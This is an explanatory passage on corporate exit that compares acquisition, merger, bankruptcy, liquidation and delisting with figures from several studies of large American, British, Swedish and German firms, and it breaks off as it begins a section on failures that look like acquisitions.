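# Acquisition rather than bankruptcy as the usual exit of large firms

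## What counts as the death of a large firm?

Large companies usually disappear from the lists of top firms because another company has bought them or merged with them. Few shut down and sell their assets piece by piece, so the factories, employees and working methods of a vanished company often carry on under a new owner.

In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) traced the 388 largest American manufacturing and mining companies of 1955. About a fifth were still on the list of top companies in 2018, and roughly twice as many had been acquired. Comparing only the two lists would count four-fifths of the 1955 companies as dead, even though their fates were very different. PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, the cereal maker. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor performance, and U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. Ma and colleagues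 warn that counting Union Carbide and National Steel as survivors may overstate survival.

### Six things that can end

A firm's "death" can mean the end of its place on a ranking, its stock listing, its legal existence, its independence, its operations, or its leaders' jobs. These often end at different times, and most can end while the others continue.

Of the possible signs that a firm is still alive, a place on a ranking is the easiest to lose. The best-known ranking is the Fortune 500, a list of companies by revenue that the American business magazine Fortune has published since 1955. According to Fortune (2024), only 49 companies have appeared in every edition. Some of the others dropped off only because they grew more slowly than their rivals. Chrysler, which ranked sixth in 1955, no longer qualifies because it belongs to Stellantis, which is based in the Netherlands, and the list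 excludes foreign companies. The rules of the list have also changed. Fortune's *A New 500 for the New Economy* (1995) introduced the first edition to rank industrial and service businesses together, so banks and retailers began competing with manufacturers for the same 500 places. Even a change of name can mislead, since some online copies of the 1955 list replace Swift, the name in the printed edition, with its later name, Esmark.

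The number of listed American firms fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,102 in 2012, but the total number of firms in the economy did not fall with it. In *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?*, Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline to firms becoming less likely to list. *Follow the assets* notes that when one public company buys another, the number of listings drops by one, but a public company still manages the assets of both.

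A firm's legal existence depends on its registration. Many large American firms are incorporated in Delaware, where section 259 of the state's corporate law provides that a merger ends the separate existence of every corporation in it except the survivor. The survivor takes over the others' property, rights and debts, and creditors can enforce those debts as if the survivor had incurred them itself. Pending lawsuits also continue. A business can also acquire a new legal identity without a merger, because companies sometimes reincorporate when they move to another state. Year of incorporation therefore makes many large firms look far too young, so Ma and colleagues did not use it to date firms.

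A firm exits when it stops being an independent company, by whatever route. A company is independent if its own board and shareholders, rather than another company, have final control over it. A company that becomes part of a larger group has therefore exited, even if it keeps its name, headquarters and legal registration. Losing a stock market listing does not by itself count as exit if the company stays in business.

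A firm's operations are its plants, its staff and the work they do. Those in charge are the directors and senior managers, whose jobs can end while everything else continues, as when a board dismisses a chief executive.

### The routes out

In an acquisition, one firm, the acquirer, buys control of another, the target. The acquirer may keep the target as a legally separate subsidiary or absorb it. In a merger, two firms combine into one. Lawyers use "merger" more broadly, for any transaction that joins two corporations into one legal entity, including many acquisitions. Statistics on "mergers" therefore usually include purchases in which one side was plainly the buyer.

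Bankruptcy is a court process for a firm that cannot pay its debts, and it can end in reorganization, sale or liquidation. The *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, explains the two main procedures for companies. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy law, the company goes out of business and is liquidated, which means a trustee sells its assets to pay its debts. Under Chapter 11, the company tries to reorganize by restructuring its debts while keeping the business going. Managers often continue to run daily operations, but the court must approve every significant decision. The U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11* adds that the company may borrow new money with the court's approval, and that creditors whose rights the reorganization plan would affect may vote on it.

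The old shareholders are the most likely to lose everything in a reorganization. The plan often cancels their shares, and creditors usually receive the new ones, so a company can come out of Chapter 11 with the same factories, name and perhaps managers, but different owners. A Chapter 11 filing does not guarantee that the business will survive. The New York City Bar Association's *Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* page notes that companies also use the procedure for an orderly liquidation.

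A firm is delisted for cause when a stock exchange removes it for failing the exchange's requirements, for example because it has made losses for several years or because its market value or share price is too low. Nasdaq, one of the two main American exchanges, requires a closing bid price of at least $1 a share. A company that stays below that level for thirty business days in a row has 180 days to recover, and in some cases a further 180. In December 2025 the regulator approved a harsher rule, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2025). If a share closes at ten cents or less for ten business days in a row, Nasdaq immediately suspends trading in it. Investors can generally still trade the share over the counter, through dealers rather than on the exchange, and the company continues to exist. Nasdaq has found that prices this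 low often indicate deep financial or operational distress, so a delisting for cause may well come before some other exit.

A public company that goes private leaves the public markets and can stop filing regular reports. According to the SEC's investor guide *Going Private*, a company may deregister its shares once it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 if it lacks significant assets. It can go private through a merger or through a tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from their holders. It can also use a reverse stock split, for example by exchanging every 1,000 old shares for one new share and paying cash to holders with too few shares to get a new one.

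The table shows the typical American case for each route. "Top jobs" are the jobs of those in charge, and the acquisition and merger rows describe the firm that disappears.

| Route | Ranking | Listing | Legal existence | Independence | Operations | Top jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Ends | Ends | Continues in a subsidiary; otherwise ends | Ends | Usually continue | Acquirer decides |
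| Merger | Passes to the combined firm | Usually ends | Usually ends | Ends | Usually continue | Some end |
| Bankruptcy: reorganization | May continue | Usually ends; new shares may get a listing | Usually continues | Usually continues, with new owners | Continue, often smaller | Often continue at first |
| Bankruptcy: sale of the business | Ends | Ends | Usually ends once the court case closes | Ends | Continue under the buyer | Buyer decides |
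| Liquidation | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends | End | End |
| Delisting for cause | May continue | Ends | Continues | Continues | Continue | Continue |
| Going private | Ends if the firm stops publishing accounts | Ends | Usually continues | Depends on the buyer | Continue | Depends on the buyer |

Liquidation is the only row in which all six end. It is also the row that the word "death" most naturally brings to mind.

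Going private is hard to classify, and published figures depend on how it was classified. In *Global delisting trends*, an article for the World Federation of Exchanges, Liu associates it with voluntary delisting. Doidge and colleagues count a listed firm as acquired if a private buyer takes it over, even if the buyer is a shell company set up for the purchase. Such shell companies made more than a fifth of all acquisitions in almost every year after 2003, which helps explain why voluntary departures look so rare in their data. Liu's category of involuntary delisting has a different problem, because it combines companies in liquidation with companies whose share price merely fell too low for the exchange.

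### Routines

Even "operations continue" is ambiguous, because a factory can stay open under a new owner while the way people work in it disappears. Economists call this a routine, meaning a repeated way of working that an organization keeps even as its members change. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) uses the routine as its basic unit of analysis. Examples include the steps a bank follows to approve a loan, or those a carmaker follows to take a new model from design to the assembly line.

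*Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (Foss 2006) describes how Nelson and Winter's book tries to develop the idea of routines from individual skill. A practised cyclist cannot fully explain how to keep a bicycle upright, and a good production team likewise knows more than its manuals contain. Nelson and Winter held that routines consist largely of such tacit knowledge, which makes them persistent and hard to copy exactly. Firms do change their routines, mostly when performance is poor or conditions shift, through a search process that the book likens to genetic mutation. Gilbert's later definition, in the Managing Research Library's *routine* entry, emphasizes that the activities in a routine depend on one another. If so, liquidation should be especially destructive, because selling a firm in pieces separates the machines from the people who knew how to run them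 and disperses those people among several employers.

Some evolutionary economists compare routines to genes and firms to the organisms that carry them. The comparison is loose, but it helps distinguish two kinds of "death", the loss of a firm's independence and the decay of its routines. A firm can lose its independence with its routines intact, or keep its name, listing and board while its routines decay.

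Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, contrasts Nelson and Winter's approach with that of the organization scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, who regard routines as less stable and emphasize that people alter them while carrying them out. If routines change even without a takeover, a researcher who finds different working methods five years after an acquisition cannot simply attribute the difference to the acquirer.

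### From failure to exit routes

For a long time, most research on firm exit did not make these distinctions. *Understanding firm exit* (Cefis, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 142 articles from 1991 to 2020, selected from an initial 363 by journal standing and relevance. The older studies tend to treat exit as a single event that signals failure, partly because national statistical offices often recorded that a firm had gone without recording how. Italy's began to register different types of exit only around 2009–2010. Many researchers therefore inferred exit from a firm's absence from a database. One study counted a firm as gone after three consecutive years with no recorded sales or assets, which made it impossible to distinguish bankruptcies from closures or acquisitions.

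An early exception was a 1991 paper by Schary, who separated merger, voluntary liquidation and bankruptcy, and concluded that a firm's own characteristics are not enough to predict every form of exit. Others followed as better data became available, and Cefis and colleagues sum up the change in outlook as "exit ≠ failure". The best evidence for separating the forms of exit is that the same factor can make one more likely and another less likely. In a study of British firms, macroeconomic instability raised the risk of bankruptcy and lowered the risk of acquisition. Among new Japanese firms, those with more patents were less likely to go bankrupt and more likely to exit by merger. A researcher who combined bankruptcies with acquisitions and mergers could find that instability or patents had little effect on exit, because the opposing effects would partly cancel out.

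Acquisitions range from sales of thriving firms at a premium to fire sales in which the buyer wants to strip the assets. The meaning of an acquisition also varies by country. Mergers rise during booms in the United States but during downturns in Japan, because many Japanese mergers are rescues.

The older view survives in economics, in work on how whole industries grow. A standard method splits an industry's productivity growth into contributions from plants that continue, plants that enter and plants that exit. The contribution of an exiting plant is

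−(its previous share of the industry) × (its previous productivity − the industry average).

If a plant with 2% of the industry and productivity 10% below average closes, its exit contributes −0.02 × −0.10, a gain of 0.2%, to the industry's productivity. Exit raises productivity only if the plants that leave are less productive than average. This calculation works for plants because a factory that changes hands counts as continuing. It can mislead when applied to firms, because a company that is more productive than average counts as an exit and a loss when a rival buys it, even though its factories may be running as before.

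Most of the newer studies treat the exit routes as independent risks, assuming that a firm's chance of bankruptcy has no bearing on its chance of acquisition. Cefis and colleagues call this a strong assumption, which researchers make so that they can estimate their models with the data they have. It looks especially doubtful for large firms, because a company close to bankruptcy has good reason to look for a buyer. Their review also covers many studies of start-ups and small firms, so its list of exit routes probably applies to large companies better than any particular exit rate does.

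These distinctions matter because people cite the mortality of firms as a limit on their power, arguing that even a very large company will not last. The strength of that argument depends on which parts of the firm end. Liquidation divides a firm's assets among many buyers, whereas an acquisition can transfer them intact to a single owner, which becomes larger. People now ask whether AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most management decisions and do most of the work, would be mortal in the same way. All six endings could apply to them, although the last would take an unfamiliar form because "those in charge" would be mostly software. An acquirer could shut those systems down or keep them running with new instructions.

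## How do large firms leave the lists of top companies?

Ma and colleagues traced 388 industrial companies of 1955. In 2018, 21% were still on the Fortune list in their own right, and another 21% belonged to a company on the list. Foreign firms had bought a further 22%.

If 21% stayed, 79% left. Acquisitions account for 21 + 22 = 43 of those 79 percentage points, so their share of the departures is at least

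43 ÷ 79 ≈ 54%.

The fate of the other 36%, about 140 companies, is less clear. Some may still exist but have shrunk too much to rank among the 1,000 largest companies in 2018. Others may have been bought by American companies that were too small for the list, or that publish no accounts and so cannot appear on it. Others closed. If such buyers acquired half of the 140, acquisitions would make up 77% of the departures.

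Ma and colleagues tabulate the outcomes of twenty of the companies, the ten largest food makers and the ten largest metal makers of 1955. Six carried on, sometimes in a very different business, as when American Can became Primerica, which now sells life insurance. Other firms acquired eight, and the table lists the remaining six as "dissolved", including Armour, Borden, Bethlehem Steel and Ralston Purina. Some of these six had their businesses sold to other firms rather than closed. Nestlé bought Ralston Purina in 2001 and still makes its pet food, and International Steel Group bought nearly all of Bethlehem's assets out of bankruptcy in 2003. At least some of the unexplained 36% therefore passed to buyers, and the true share of acquisitions is probably well above 54%.

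The companies that replaced those leaving the list were often just as old. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 were founded between 1880 and 1920, but only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. Others, such as Xerox and Harley-Davidson, grew into the top group later. The median age of the largest industrial companies rose from 57 years in 1955 to 98 in 2018, even though four-fifths of the 1955 group had left the list.

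Turnover was faster in retail and wholesale. Only nine of the 50 largest companies of the mid-1950s were still among the 50 largest in 2018. Of the 41 that left, Macy's, the department store group, had acquired eight, the supermarket company Albertsons three, and other top-50 retailers three more. That makes at least 14 acquisitions, or 34% of departures. This share is lower than for industrial companies partly because it counts only buyers that were themselves among the top 50 retailers, whereas the industrial figure counts foreign buyers and any buyer among the 1,000 largest American companies. The lower share is therefore weak evidence that retailers closed more often.

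### Large companies outside the United States

Meeks and Whittington (2023), in *Death on the stock exchange*, traced 1,513 large companies that had shares quoted on British exchanges in 1948. Only 19 were still independent and quoted in 2018. According to *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), a Cambridge Judge Business School article about the study, 83% disappeared through takeover. Another 89, about 6%, failed through liquidation or through receivership or administration, in which an outsider takes charge of a company that cannot pay its debts. A further 17 simply stopped being quoted.

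Takeovers therefore outnumbered outright failures by about fourteen to one. The article gives the number of takeovers as 1,555, which is more than all the companies in the study, so the percentage is safer to use. The article also does not account for about a tenth of the companies, but even if all of those had failed, takeover would still be by far the most common exit. The study excludes finance, mining and agriculture, but it covers a much broader group of companies than a list of a few hundred very large firms.

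About half of the British companies disappeared in each decade, except just after the Second World War, when more survived because of controls on takeovers. This suggests that how many disappeared depended on the supply of willing buyers as well as the health of the companies.

Hannah (1997), in *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'*, followed the world's 100 largest industrial firms from 1912 to 1995. Most either disappeared or declined, and the American firms were slightly more likely to disappear than the German and British ones. Hannah counted both takeovers and closures as disappearances, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the firms were acquired.

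### Removals from the S&P 500

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American listed companies, chosen by a committee. A complete count of why companies were removed from the index is hard to find, but several partial counts narrow the range of possible figures for each reason.

Business Insider's *Since 1980, The S&P 500 Has Dumped 320 Stocks Because They Stunk* reports that Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan Asset Management attributed more than 320 removals from the index between 1980 and 2014 to business distress. Most removals happened because the company accepted an offer above its share price, merged with another member of the index, or moved its legal home abroad. The distress group also includes companies that another firm bought after their value had collapsed, so the number of outright failures is lower than the distress count.

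*The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) lists about 700 removals between 1981 and 2013. By Cembalest's count, distress would be the reason for a little under half of these.

Greenwood and Sammon were studying how share prices react when a company joins or leaves the index, so they needed companies that went on trading. They excluded any company that, within 100 days of the change, was the target of an acquisition, made an acquisition, or joined or left a stock exchange. They also dropped companies with missing data. Only 263 of roughly 850 removals from 1981 to 2020, or 31%, passed these tests (35% if the total was 750, as their text states). About 71% of companies joining the index passed the same tests. The gap suggests that many of the removed companies had just been bought or had otherwise left the stock market, although the published totals do not separate acquisitions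 from other exits.

A larger share of recent removals look like demotions. Of the companies removed in the 1990s, 24% passed Greenwood and Sammon's tests, compared with 39% of those removed between 2010 and 2020. A growing share of the companies that passed moved straight into the S&P MidCap, an index of medium-sized companies, and so remained independent.

CXO Advisory, an investment research service, examined 61 removals that followed changes in market value between April 2020 and early November 2025, or about eleven a year. Greenwood and Sammon's table shows about 20 removals a year for all reasons between 2010 and 2020. If the total has stayed near that level, changes in market value account for roughly half of recent removals, and acquisitions and all other events account for the rest. According to the bank Chase, acquisitions remain among the most common reasons for a change in the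 index. In February 2026, for example, Ciena replaced Dayforce, which had been acquired.

### All listed companies

The figures so far cover large companies, but the best-known statistics on corporate deaths cover every listed company, including many small ones. In 1996, when the number of American listings peaked, 56% of listed companies were "micro-caps", very small companies that together made up about 2% of the stock market's value.

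In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They used Compustat, a database of company accounts, and treated a company as dead from the year it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5%, liquidation 3.5%, privatization 2.8%, and a few rare events about 1%. The rest fell into two vague categories, "other" (28.0%) and "unlisted" (15.2%).

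Mergers and acquisitions outnumbered bankruptcies and liquidations by more than five to one, and made up 79% of deaths with a specific cause. But the two vague categories cover 43% of all deaths. If all of those deaths were business failures, failures would make up 51% of the total and overtake acquisitions. Daepp and colleagues' data therefore show that acquisition is the largest known cause, but not that it accounts for most deaths. The database also records hardly any deaths before 1975, probably because it left out many early companies that failed, so the percentages mainly describe the later decades.

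*Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) counts a company as dead when its shares stop trading on an American exchange. Between 1976 and 2022, 58% of these exits were mergers, 39% were delistings for cause, and 3% were voluntary.

Some of these mergers were purchases by private equity firms, which use investors' money to buy companies and sell them later. According to Mauboussin and Callahan, these purchases made up less than 2% of merger delistings from 1977 to 2000 and more than 20% since then. The shell companies that Doidge and colleagues count as acquirers accounted for more than 30% in the 1980s.

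### Why 39% and 8% can both be right

Bankruptcy and liquidation together make up 8% of the firm deaths in Daepp and colleagues' data. Mauboussin and Callahan, who counted different events, classified 39% of delistings as for cause.

Two studies can record the same company's death at different times and for different reasons. Suppose an exchange removes a company because its shares have traded below $1 for too long. Mauboussin and Callahan count this as a death for cause, but Daepp and colleagues still count the company as alive if it stays in business and keeps reporting its sales. If a rival buys it three years later, Daepp and colleagues can record its death then, as an acquisition.

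Delisting for cause also covers much more than bankruptcy. Companies can be delisted for missing a deadline for their accounts or having too few shareholders. The New York Stock Exchange, for instance, requires at least 400 shareholders and a market value of at least $15 million. In the classification that Doidge and colleagues use, "cause" includes nearly every delisting that is neither a merger nor one of two kinds of voluntary departure.

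Some of the companies that an exchange removed for cause probably appear under "other" or "unlisted" in Daepp and colleagues' table. Depending on how many companies in those categories failed, the failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 51%, a range that includes 39%. The periods also differ, as do the companies, since Compustat includes Canadian companies and some from overseas.

Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that bankruptcies of large public companies, those with assets of at least $355 million in 2022 dollars, made up about three-quarters of delistings for cause. This estimate would make the two studies harder to reconcile, but Mauboussin and Callahan's other figures do not support it. They put the average merger rate at 4.6% of listed companies a year. With 5,000 listed companies, a cautious average for the period, that is 230 mergers a year. At their ratio of 58 mergers to 39 delistings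 for cause, there would be about 155 delistings for cause a year. Three-quarters of 155 is 116, but their chart of large bankruptcies shows no year above 100. Smaller companies and breaches of exchange rules must therefore explain more of the 39% than they suggest.

### The recent rise in delistings for cause

Doidge and colleagues measured each exit route as a percentage of the companies listed at the start of each year, from 1975 to 2023. Mergers were the most common route in almost every year. Delistings for cause overtook them in 2009, after the financial crisis, and again in the last few years of the period, which are the strongest evidence against treating acquisition as the usual exit.

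This second reversal followed a wave of new listings. New companies joined American exchanges at a higher rate in 2021 than in any other year since 1975. Part of the wave came from special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, which raise money on a stock exchange and then look for a private business to merge with. Delistings for cause were very rare from 2014 to 2021 but rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, when many of the companies that had listed in 2020 and 2021 performed badly. Doidge and colleagues count a SPAC as a listed firm only once it has acquired a business, so their data exclude SPACs that were still looking for one.

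For listed companies as a whole, then, acquisition has not been the leading exit in every year. The reversal is much weaker evidence about large companies because, according to Doidge and colleagues, larger and older firms are less likely to be delisted for cause. Consistent with that, delistings for cause became rare in the 2010s. By then, acquirers and exchanges had removed many small companies, few new ones were listing, and the average value of a listed American company had risen from $2.05 billion in 1996 to $6.04 billion in 2012, in 2023 dollars.

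### How size changes the mix

The first three rows of the table cover large companies, and the last two cover all listed companies. Each percentage is a share of departures, and "failed" follows each study's own definition.

| Study | Companies covered | Years | Bought or merged | Failed or delisted for cause | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, industrial | 388 largest in the US | 1955–2018 | At least 54% | Not separated | Up to 46% |
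| Ma and colleagues, retail and wholesale | 50 largest in the US | Mid-1950s to 2018 | At least 34% | Not separated | Up to 66% |
| Meeks and Whittington | 1,513 large quoted companies in the UK | 1948–2018 | About 83% | About 6% | About 10% |
| Daepp and colleagues | All listed, North America | 1950–2009 | 45% | 8% | 47% |
| Mauboussin and Callahan | All listed, US | 1976–2022 | 58% | 39% | 3% |

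A high share of acquisitions does not have to mean that large companies are especially likely to be targets. If *a* is the yearly chance that someone buys a company and *c* is the yearly chance that it leaves in any other way, then

share of exits by acquisition = *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*).

Mauboussin and Callahan's average for *a*, the chance of acquisition, is 4.6%. Since mergers made up 58% of delistings, *c*, the chance of leaving in another way, must have been about 3.3%. If a group of larger companies had the same *a* but a *c* of only 1%, acquisitions would make up 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82%, of their exits. The share would be higher because these companies failed less often, even though they were acquired at the same rate.

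Newly listed companies show the same effect in real data. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study of companies that joined the stock market in "hot" periods, when investors were eager and many firms were listing, and in "cold" ones. Within five years, 41% of the hot-market companies had delisted, 60% of them through mergers or acquisitions. Of the cold-market companies, 30% had delisted, 70% of them that way. Mergers and acquisitions therefore removed about 25% of the hot-market companies and 21% of the cold-market ones, while other exits removed about 16% and 9%. Acquisitions made up a larger share of cold-market delistings, even though they removed a slightly smaller percentage of the companies, because far fewer left by other routes.

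Great size may also protect a company from takeover. Most of the 19 British survivors were among the larger companies in 1948, though Tesco was still relatively small. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's article, the larger ones survived partly because companies of that size are difficult to buy. Even if the chance of acquisition in the example above also fell by half, to 2.3%, acquisitions would still make up 70% of exits.

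Large companies seem to leave more slowly overall than listed companies in general. Daepp and colleagues find that a listed company's yearly risk of death hardly depends on its age. If that risk is a constant λ, the fraction of companies still alive after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and half are gone after (ln 2) ÷ λ years. Their estimates of this half-life centre on about ten years. At that rate, only about five of the 388 industrial companies of 1955 would have been left after 63 years. But 81 were still on the Fortune list, and staying on the list is harder than surviving.

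## Why are troubled large firms usually sold rather than shut down?

The owners and creditors of a troubled large firm can keep its present managers, close it and sell its assets piecemeal, or sell the whole business. The best choice depends on what the firm is worth under its present managers (*M*), what its assets would fetch separately (*L*), and what the whole firm is worth to the best buyer (*B*). *M* and *B* are going-concern values, meaning what a business is worth if it keeps operating as a whole. Selling the business pays best when *B* is larger than both *M* and *L*, and the price then falls between *B* and the larger of the other two.

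Suppose *M* is $30 million, *L* is $40 million and *B* is $55 million. The sellers will not accept less than $40 million, because they could get that much by liquidating, and the buyer will not pay more than $55 million. At a price of $47 million, the sellers gain $7 million compared with liquidation and the buyer gains $8 million. A second bidder who values the firm at $50 million would raise the price to at least about $50 million.

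If *B* falls to 35, liquidation pays best, because the assets still fetch 40. But a slump that lowers *B* often lowers *L* as well, since used machinery sells badly when a whole industry has too much of it. If *L* drops to 25, a sale pays best again, at a price between 30 and 35.

A firm can be worth more to a buyer than to its present owners. *The Fate of Firms* (Bergström, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2005) lists as reasons better management, savings from combining operations, easier access to finance, and tax advantages. A rival may also pay extra because the purchase removes a competitor.

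### Who makes the choice

The comparison shows which option is worth most in total, but the people who decide may not be the ones who gain from it. Suppose the firm in the example owes $60 million. If its managers carry on, the firm has a one-in-four chance of being worth $120 million and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its average value is $30 million, as before.

The shareholders would receive nothing from a sale at 47, because all the money would go to creditors. If the firm carries on, the shareholders have a one-in-four chance of keeping the 60 left after its debts are paid, worth 15 on average, so they prefer to gamble. The creditors can expect only 15 if the firm carries on, so they would much rather have the 47. A sale may therefore have to wait until the creditors or a court can force one.

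Creditors can also disagree. A bank owed 40, with first claim on the assets, is repaid in full by a liquidation or by a sale at 47, so it has little reason to wait for a buyer. The other lenders lose 7 if the bank insists on a quick liquidation. This may help explain why, in the Swedish data that Bergström and colleagues analysed, a firm's total debt and its secured debt (loans backed by particular assets) were especially useful for distinguishing firms that merged from firms that went bankrupt.

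### Why size favours a sale

Finding a buyer, checking the accounts and negotiating a contract cost money, and these costs rise more slowly than the size of the firm. If the firm in the example were a hundredth as large, a sale would bring at most $150,000 more than liquidation. If the deal cost $200,000 to arrange, the owners would do better to liquidate it, even though *M*, *L* and *B* were in the same proportions.

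A large firm also tends to own more things that lose value when it stops operating. A brand is worth less once the product has left the shops, and customers with long contracts soon find another supplier. These losses lower *L* relative to *B*.

It is less clear that large firms have more possible buyers. *Determinants of acquisition and failure* (Köke, 2001) cites the opposite argument, that few buyers can afford a very large company. But large firms often consist of several businesses that can operate separately, and many more buyers can afford one division than the whole group. An owner can sell each division as a working business and end the parent company while most of its operations continue.

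Dutch data suggest that breakups are common among larger firms. Cefis and Marsili (2007), in *Going, Going, Gone*, used the national business register to separate three kinds of exit. Manufacturers that failed had six employees on average, those that merged or were sold had about 34, and those that exited through "radical restructuring" had 227. The last category includes firms that split into several units, some of which went to other companies, but also firms that changed their legal or economic identity, so it overstates how many broke up.

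Lenders and governments may also want a large firm to keep operating because its closure would hurt suppliers, employees and other banks. When the German construction group Holzmann was in severe difficulty in 1999, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder led a rescue in which its creditors agreed to lend it another two billion marks. Holzmann still became insolvent in 2002. In 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. Economics Observatory's *Why did Credit Suisse fail and what does it mean for banking* describes Credit Suisse as the first failure of a large, interconnected bank considered "too big to fail". Such pressure can keep a business going even when its creditors would get more money from liquidation.

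### How size affects each risk

If these arguments are right, size should reduce the risk of failure more than the risk of acquisition. Several studies have estimated the two risks separately. They usually compare firms that survive a given year with those that fail and those that are acquired, holding other characteristics such as debt and profits constant.

*The End of the Corporate Life Cycle* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2013), the largest of these studies, covers 10,219 American listed companies between 1978 and 2009. It excludes banks, utilities and companies listed for less than five years. Of 6,438 exits, 54% were takeovers and 28% were failures, a category that includes bankruptcy, liquidation and delisting for financial reasons. Size made no clear difference to the risk of takeover, but a company one standard deviation larger than the average for its industry had roughly half the odds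 of failing in a given year.

Takeovers account for a larger share of exits among larger companies because those companies fail less often. Loderer and Waelchli put the yearly risk for a typical 25-year-old company at 3.85% for takeover and 1.99% for failure, so takeovers make up about 66% of these exits. For a company one standard deviation larger, the risks would be about 3.8% and 1.0%, which raises the share of takeovers to about 78%.

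Swedish manufacturers show a similar pattern. *Live or Let Die?* (Greenaway, Gullstrand and Kneller, 2007) followed 3,570 of them with more than 50 employees from 1980 to 1996. About half of the exits were mergers or acquisitions, less than a quarter were closures, and most of the rest were moves to a different industry. Larger firms were less likely to close, but size had no clear effect on their chance of being acquired. Acquisition was more likely relative to closure in industries that were expensive to enter, perhaps because buying an existing firm was the easiest way in.

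The German evidence on acquisitions differs. Köke studied 1,670 medium-sized and large companies, both listed and unlisted, between 1986 and 1995. Buyers took control of 418 of them, and 31 went bankrupt. Köke excluded another six that closed without going bankrupt. In the year before the outcome, surviving companies had average assets of 1,847 million marks, compared with 777 million for acquired companies and 420 million for those that failed. Size therefore seems to protect German firms from both acquisition and bankruptcy. But these averages don't account for other differences between the companies, and a few very large survivors inflate the gap. The median survivor had assets of 251 million marks, compared with 186 million for the median acquired company.

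Cefis and Marsili did control for age, innovation and type of industry, in a sample of 3,275 Dutch manufacturers with at least ten employees. They too found that larger firms were less likely to fail or be acquired. However, larger firms were more likely to restructure radically, so they may seem less likely to be acquired partly because sales of their separate units were counted as restructuring. A British study of listed companies that Greenaway and colleagues cite also found that the risks of bankruptcy and acquisition fell sharply with size.

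Large firms fail less often in these studies, but the findings differ on whether buyers avoid them. This may be partly because the samples cover different ranges of firm size. The Dutch sample includes firms with ten employees, whereas every company in the American sample was large enough to have kept a stock market listing for at least five years. None of the samples consists only of very large firms, so they provide little evidence about the few companies that are too big for almost anyone to buy.

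### When buyers are scarce

A troubled firm's most natural buyers are its competitors, who know how to use its plants. But a slump that hurts the firm usually hurts them too, and they may be unable to borrow. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument in 1992, and Bergström and colleagues tested it on about 16,000 Swedish firms with at least 20 employees. Their data cover 1990 to 1994, which included a deep recession and the start of the recovery. About 1% of the firms merged in 1991, compared with 4.7% in 1994, when the economy was growing again.

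Bankruptcies were more common overall in the recession, but firms in the industries with the highest bankruptcy rates were less likely to file during the bad years than in better ones. Bergström and colleagues suggest that these firms avoided filing because their assets would have sold for too little. In terms of the three values, *B* and *L* had both fallen, so continuing under the present managers became the best of three poor options.

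Acquisition is least reliable as an alternative to failure when a whole industry is in trouble. Using American data, Loderer and Waelchli classed an industry as distressed if its median sales were shrinking and its median share return was below −30%, which happened in about 4% of cases. During such distress, companies older than the median were more likely to fail and less likely to be taken over than at other times. Older companies tend to specialize, so their plants may have few uses outside the industry.

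### Sales and reorganization in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy can allow a sale that was impossible before. In the earlier example, the business was worth 55 to the best buyer but owed 60. Anyone who acquired the company's shares would also take on its debts, and would lose money even if the shares were free. For a sale to happen, either the creditors must agree to accept less or the buyer must be able to acquire the business without the debts.

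American courts allow a bankrupt company to sell its assets under section 363 of the bankruptcy law. The company usually finds a first bidder, known as a "stalking horse", whose offer sets a minimum price. The court approves the rules for the auction, which often include a fee for the first bidder if someone else wins. After other bidders have had a chance to compete, the judge decides whether to approve the sale. The buyer normally receives the assets free of most old debts, and the creditors divide the money in order of priority. The old company sells the assets the buyer did not want and then closes.

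A large firm can sell its main business within weeks of filing for bankruptcy. The bank Lehman Brothers filed in September 2008, and within a week a court had approved the sale of its main North American business to Barclays. Chrysler filed in April 2009 and sold most of its business about six weeks later to a new company managed by Fiat. In both cases, many employees kept working for the buyer while the old company was liquidated.

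A quick sale protects a business that is losing customers every day, but it leaves little time for rival bidders to appear. Chrysler drew only one serious offer, and its senior lenders recovered about 29 cents on the dollar. Some of them objected that the American government, which was financing the deal, had pushed it through on terms that favoured other creditors.

How often bankruptcy ends in a sale depends partly on the law. In Sweden in the early 1990s, a trustee took control of a bankrupt firm and sold it, either in pieces or as a working business. Bergström and colleagues report that trustees often sold firms as working businesses, probably more often than in the United States. Swedish firms had few other ways to survive. An agreement to reduce debts could cover only unsecured loans, and the firm had to repay more than a quarter of the amount owed on them within a year. Such agreements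 made up 0.46% of insolvency filings in 1994.

In the United States, Chapter 11 accounted for about 45% of business bankruptcy filings in 1991 and more than 24% in most years of that decade. These figures are based on how cases began, so the share of firms that reorganized and stayed independent must have been lower. Most business filings come from small firms, which have less to reorganize than a steelmaker or an airline.

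### Failures that look like acquisitions

If a buyer can take over a bankrupt company, a high acquisition rate may include many failures. Union Carbide and National Steel, two of the industrial companies that Ma and colleagues traced from 1955, show how different acquisitions can be.

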